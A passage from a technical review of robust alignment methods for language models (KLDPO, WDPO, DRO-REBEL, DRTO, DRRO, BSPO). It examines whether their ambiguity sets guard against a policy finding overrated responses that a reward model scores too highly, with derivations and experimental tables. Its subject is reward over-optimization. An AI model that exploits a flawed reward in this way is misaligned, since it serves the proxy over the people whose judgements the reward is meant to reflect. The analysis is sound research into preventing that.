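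This method limits the policy by maximizing the reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. It does not define an ambiguity set, search for a worst-case distribution, or bound the proxy error. Miao et al. similarly use Mahalanobis distance to penalize unusual responses.

A small penalty at every token also doesn't ensure that the whole response stays close. The expected token-by-token KL divergences add up exactly to the KL divergence between whole responses, but Wasserstein distances don't add up this way. Suppose the reference policy always begins with "Yes" and gives reasons in favor, but would give reasons against if it had begun with "No". A policy that begins with "No" and then follows the reference policy is penalized only for that first token, which may be close to "Yes", even though the rest of the response differs from what the reference policy would have written.

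### Many dimensions

Embeddings and features usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes it hard for a ball around a sample to contain the distribution that generated it. The $n^{-1/d}$ rate mentioned earlier comes from geometry. Suppose responses are spread evenly over the $d$-dimensional unit cube, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The region within $r$ of one sampled response has a volume of at most $(2r)^d$, so at most $n(2r)^d$ of the probability lies within $r$ of any of the $n$ samples. This bound is one half when $r = \tfrac12(2n)^{-1/d}$. At least half of the probability then has to move a distance of at least $r$ to reach the sample, so the Wasserstein distance is at least $r/2 = \tfrac14(2n)^{-1/d}$.

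| Dimensions | Minimum distance, 1,000 samples | Minimum distance, 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.232 | 0.216 |
| 1,000 | 0.248 | 0.246 |

With 1,000 dimensions, a thousand times as much data reduces this minimum by less than 1%.

One reply is that real responses don't fill the space. If they lie near a surface with ten dimensions, the same argument applies with $d = 10$, however many features the model has. A developer can also choose a cost that uses only a few features, but then the distance between two responses that differ only in the omitted features is zero.

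Another reply is that the ball doesn't need to contain the true distribution. Kuhn and colleagues describe many linear prediction models for which the robust value equals the nominal mean plus $L\rho$. For one such model with fixed parameters, a radius of $1.96\,\sigma/(L\sqrt n)$ adds the usual margin for sampling error, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss. This formula doesn't include the number of dimensions. Training chooses among many parameter settings, so it needs a somewhat larger margin.

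Both replies concern sampling error, but *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* notes that its radius has a different purpose. Its ambiguity set surrounds the original population instead of a sample, and the radius stays fixed because more data from one state doesn't make another state more similar to it. The radius needed for an optimized policy likewise depends on how far the policy moves.

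Distances are also less informative in high dimensions. If responses have 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, the nearest of a million sampled responses is still about 90% as far from a new response as an average one. A ball around the sample large enough to contain the reference policy would then also contain policies that give one arbitrary response about 90% of the time.

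## What robust training methods for language models cover

Most robust training methods for language models put an ambiguity set around data the developer already has, and few put one around the responses an optimizer might find. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual approach, which uses the collected preferences as the nominal distribution.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) follows this recipe with two methods, KLDPO and WDPO. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025) also follow it, with robust versions of the standard training procedures. Two other methods build the ambiguity set from responses that the policy has just generated: DRO-REBEL, from *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026), and DRTO,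 from *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026). DRRO, by Wang and colleagues, puts the set around the reward model's scores. In the table, a novel response is one absent from the preference data.

| Method | What the set surrounds | Distance | Can a novel response enter the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Comparisons | KL | No |
| WDPO | Comparisons | Wasserstein | In theory; the algorithm considers only tiny changes to existing responses |
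| Mandal et al. | Preference data | Total variation, Wasserstein | Only if its loss is known |
| DRO-REBEL | Pairs of the policy's latest responses | KL, chi-squared, Wasserstein | Once the policy has produced it |
| DRTO | Segments of the policy's latest responses | KL, chi-squared | Once the policy has produced it |
| DRRO | Scores of all possible responses | Wasserstein | Yes |

### Sets around comparisons

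Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to it. The loss is small when training has raised the probability of the preferred response much more than that of the other.

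KLDPO and WDPO minimize the largest average of this loss over a set of distributions. These are distributions over whole comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. KLDPO gives comparison $i$ in the data a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ and gives comparisons outside the data no weight. This is the tilt from the KL dual, with $\tau$ fixed instead of the radius.

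Reweighting suits a change in people's preferences. If 80% of judges preferred the first of two responses when the developer collected the data, and only 20% do now, the KL divergence of the new labels from the old ones is $0.6 \ln 4$, or about 0.83 nats. The divergence is finite because the responses are the same and both labels already had positive probability.

A Wasserstein set can also include comparisons between new responses. Searching all of them is impractical, so WDPO uses an approximation for small radii:

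$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i) + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\nabla_z \ell(z_i)\rVert^2}.$$

The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when comparison $z_i$ changes slightly. Sahu and Wells implement this penalty for WDPO and for their own method. Because tokens are discrete, they take the gradient with respect to the tokens' embeddings and keep the labels fixed.

This penalty can miss N even when N is close to D, because the loss may be flat around D and rise steeply just before N. The approximation also assumes a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, which makes sense for sampling error but not for a policy that moves away from the data.

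Xu and colleagues tested both methods mainly on changes in the judge's preferences. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences weighted 10% towards anger and 90% towards fear, then shifted the weight towards anger at test time. DPO's reward fell sharply, while the reward for both robust versions stayed fairly steady. In another experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 objectives. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five test objectives, including three that were absent from the training preferences.

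A third experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on new tasks. One version of KLDPO raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.75 on an instruction-following test and from 0.03 to 0.22 on mathematics, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.36 on multistep reasoning. The three experiments provide useful evidence about changes in preferences and tasks, but none tested whether a policy had found responses that a reward model overrates.

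The theory behind the two methods also requires fairly small sets. It assumes that under every distribution in the set, the feature differences between paired responses vary in every direction. A KL set of radius $\ln n$ around $n$ comparisons includes a distribution that puts all its probability on one comparison, which violates this assumption if there is more than one feature.

According to Sahu and Wells, Mandal and co-authors apply robust optimization both when fitting the reward model and when training the policy. An unrestricted total variation set can include N, but the set's robust value depends on the largest loss anywhere. An algorithm that calculates the worst case from training losses alone can only reweight the training data, even if the set allows more in theory.

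### Sets around the policy's own responses

DRO-REBEL has a moving centre. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each prompt, and a reward model scores both. The method then fits a new policy so that the change in the responses' relative probability matches the difference in their scores. The loss for one pair is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right] - \bigl[\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\bigr]\right)^2,$$

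where $\eta$ sets the size of the policy's change. The robust version minimizes the worst average of this loss over a set around the round's pairs.

If the policy produces N, N is in the nominal distribution for that round, so even a KL set can give it more weight. But the loss treats the reward model's score as correct. Suppose A to D have a true quality of 1 and N has a true quality of −8. With the errors from the running example, the scores for A, B, C, D and N are 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. At the start of a round the two policies are the same, so the loss is the squared difference in scores, which is 1 for the pair (N, A) and 0.25 for the pair (D, A). The KL adversary therefore gives (N, A) more weight, and training pushes harder towards N.

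Sahu and Wells allow for errors in the scores but assume that the errors in score differences average zero for any given prompt and pair of responses. A reward model that consistently overrates N violates that assumption. Under their assumptions, they prove that the squared error in the policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ for the Wasserstein and KL versions, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. This rate is faster than the one Xu's group proved for KLDPO and WDPO, but it describes how quickly training finds the best policy for a given set and doesn't expand what the set covers.

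They repeated the emotion and ArmoRM experiments, in which the chi-squared version held up best. They also trained Llama models on prompts from one dataset and tested them on comparisons from another, HH-RLHF, so both the prompts and the judgements changed. The figures are the percentages of test comparisons in which training moved the policy towards the preferred response.

| Method | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
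|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL, not robust | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 | 78.0 |

In this test, the trained policies only assigned probabilities to responses already in HH-RLHF and generated none of their own, so the test cannot show what an optimizer would find.

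DRTO works with smaller pieces of text. It extends reinforced token optimization (RTO), which gives the policy a reward at every token, and divides each response into up to eight segments. The cuts come where the policy gave its chosen token a probability below 0.05, which often marks a new step in the reasoning. The KL version tilts the weights towards segments with high loss. The chi-squared version minimizes

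$$\bar L + \sqrt{\rho\,\operatorname{Var}(L)},$$

where $\bar L$ and $\operatorname{Var}(L)$ are the mean and variance of the segment losses. This equals the chi-squared robust value when none of the implied weights is negative, and is otherwise an upper bound.

Jin and colleagues used small sets, with a radius of 0.01 for KL and 0.1 for chi-squared. A kind of segment that makes up 1% of the nominal distribution can rise to about 2.7% in the KL set and 4.1% in the chi-squared set.

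At the start of an update, a token's loss is the negative of its advantage (how much better the token did than expected), so a high loss does not mean a high proxy error. An overrated response tends to have a high advantage and therefore a low loss, so the worst case gives it less weight. This may slow the policy's move towards N, but it would slow the move towards a truly excellent response just as much.

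Jin's group trained Llama3-8B on mathematics and Qwen3-8B on programming. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Main shift from training | RTO | DRTO, KL | DRTO, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Small | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | Prompt format | 74.4 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | Language | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 | Difficulty | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
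| GPQA | Difficulty and topic | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval | Writing single functions | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| MBPP | Broader Python problems | 60.6 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

Each figure comes from a single training run. Some of the programming gains may reflect a weak baseline, since ordinary supervised training scored 69.4 on MBPP and 40.5 on LiveCodeBench. When trained and tested on GSM8K, RTO scored 80.2 and the robust versions scored 80.1 and 79.8, so robust training seems to help mainly when the test differs from the training data.

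The robust guarantee doesn't explain that benefit, because reweighting segments of answers to English problems cannot produce a distribution of answers to Spanish ones. More likely, extra training on difficult segments taught the model something that carried over to Spanish problems.

### Sets around the reward function

DRRO does account for errors in the reward model. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues list the scores of all possible responses as a vector $\hat r$. The nominal distribution puts all its probability on this vector, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution over score vectors within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the nominal distribution. The transport cost between two vectors is their $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

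A policy's expected reward depends only on the average score vector, so the set reduces to all vectors $\hat r + \Delta$ with $\sum_i |\Delta_i| \le \delta$. The adversary can change the score of any single response, including N, by up to $\delta$. This holds whether or not N was in the training data, because the adversary changes scores rather than moving probability between responses.

The usual robust objective would maximize the policy's worst-case value. The most damaging change takes $\delta$ from the score of the response the policy produces most often, so the worst-case value is

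$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

The penalty is the same whether the most common response has the highest score or the lowest. Wang's group consider this too pessimistic. They instead minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in value between the policy and the best policy for the same scores. If every score fell by one point, every policy's value would fall by the same amount, so regret would not change.

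To derive the worst-case regret, fix the response $i$ that the best policy would always produce. The regret is then

$$\hat r_i - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j + (1-\pi_i)\,\Delta_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \pi_j \Delta_j.$$

Each point of budget spent on response $i$ raises the regret by $1-\pi_i$. A point spent on another response $j$ raises it by at most $\pi_j$, which cannot exceed $1-\pi_i$. The adversary can therefore do no better than add the whole budget to $\hat r_i$. Choosing the worst $i$ gives

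$$\delta + \max_i\{\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i\} - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j.$$

The worst competitor is a high-scoring response that the policy rarely produces. The best policy under this objective puts most of its probability on the top-scoring response and some on close competitors. This policy approaches equal probability for every response as $\delta$ grows.

With the same scores and true qualities as before, the errors add up to 10.8, so the set includes the true qualities only if the budget is at least 10.8.

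| Budget | N's probability, regret | True quality, regret | N's probability, value | True quality, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −8 | 100% | −8 |
| 1 | 75% | −5.75 | 50% | −3.5 |
| 10.8 | 26% | −1.33 | 20% | −0.8 |

Both objectives make the policy produce N less often. Optimizing worst-case value does better here because it relies less on the scores, which are highest for the worst response. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, optimizing regret gives true quality at least as high at any given budget. The reward model misranks N, but it may rank responses to a typical prompt well enough for regret to be the better choice overall.

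Their experiment supports using regret. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against one reward model and evaluated it with a larger "gold" model that agreed with the first on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives each method's largest improvement in gold reward over the initial policy during training, averaged over five runs. The KL column gives the distance from the initial policy when gold reward peaked. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are standard reinforcement learning methods.

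| Method | Peak gold reward | Training reward at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Standard robust optimization | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The better version of DRRO still gained 1.10 points more on the training reward than on the gold reward, so it reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. The other version did worse than PPO. Wang's group also used the gold model to set the initial budget, and a developer without one would not know when the gold reward had peaked and training should stop.

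### One budget for every response

The set allows the same change in D's score as in N's. If people have judged D hundreds of times, its score may be accurate to within half a point, but the adversary can still move it by the full budget. A budget large enough for N is therefore too large for D.

The total is also hard to interpret because it covers errors on every possible response. An error of 0.1 on each of a million responses uses 100,000 points. The implementation avoids such totals by rescaling the budget to a small group of sampled responses. The default is 2.5 points per sampled response, and the adversary can pool these points across the group.

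During training, the method turns the worst-case regret into a bonus for sampled responses. The bonus is largest for responses with a high score and a low probability within the group. An overrated response such as N may therefore receive a larger bonus than the others when the policy first samples it. Once N becomes common, the bonus shifts to other responses. This keeps the policy from relying on one response, but it does not discourage unfamiliar ones.

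The version that reached 1.43 increases the budget for a prompt as the policy's answers to it move away from the reference policy, but familiar and unfamiliar answers to the same prompt still share one budget.

Wang and colleagues consider a set without this limitation in their theory, though not in their training algorithm. Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the reward model's training data, and require

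$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,|r(y) - \hat r(y)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Errors on rare responses now use up little of the budget. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the error can be as large as 0.5 on a response with $\mu = 0.1$, and as large as 50,000 on one with $\mu = 10^{-6}$. For a single prompt, the worst-case value is the policy's mean score minus $\varepsilon$ times the largest ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. If a policy produces the rarer response once in 1,000 times, the penalty is at least 50 points.

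This penalty depends on coverage, which is appropriate for a guard against novel responses. But $\mu$ must give every response positive probability, so the developer needs a model of the training data rather than the sample itself. The penalty for producing $y$ also grows without limit as $\mu(y)$ approaches zero, so the set in effect forbids $y$ and provides no estimate of how wrong its score might be.

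### Limiting the policy instead

An ambiguity set limits an imagined adversary, whereas a KL penalty limits the actual policy. The penalty replaces the score with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0),$$

and the policy that maximizes this expression is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$. The worst distribution for the proxy error in a KL set around $\pi_0$ has the same form, with the error $e(y)$ in place of the score. The first distribution produces the responses that users see, while the second exists only to calculate a bound. A method can use both: DRTO reweights segments within an ambiguity set and also subtracts reward when the policy moves away from its reference.

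The similarity suggests that limiting how far the policy moves from the reference policy makes a wider ambiguity set unnecessary. If training keeps the policy within $\rho$ nats of the reference policy, the policy is in the KL set of that radius, and the set's robust value bounds the policy's mean error. An untruncated softmax gives every response positive probability, so the support argument doesn't apply.

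But the KL penalty, like Na and colleagues' Wasserstein penalty, measures distance from the reference policy rather than from the reward model's data, so it can be zero even where the reward model is badly wrong. The bound also depends on the reward model's errors on the reference policy's rarest responses, which nobody has judged. Kwa and colleagues show that if those errors are heavy-tailed, even a small KL limit does not protect against them.

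A tight limit also restricts how much the policy can improve. In Wang's experiment, which used no KL penalty, the gold reward of PPO, GRPO and DRRO peaked between 27 and 39 nats from the initial policy. A KL set with a radius of 32.5 nats includes policies that always produce an event that had a probability of about one in 100 trillion under the initial policy. No developer could sample enough responses to estimate the error on such events. A limit of 5 or 10 nats would give a more informative bound, but would stop the policy before it reached those peaks.

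BSPO, by Dai and colleagues, centres the limit on the reward model's data. This answers the objection about the centre, but holding the policy back still has drawbacks. Although BSPO performed best in its developers' own experiments, its gold reward peaked at only 0.96 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, below both PPO and GRPO.
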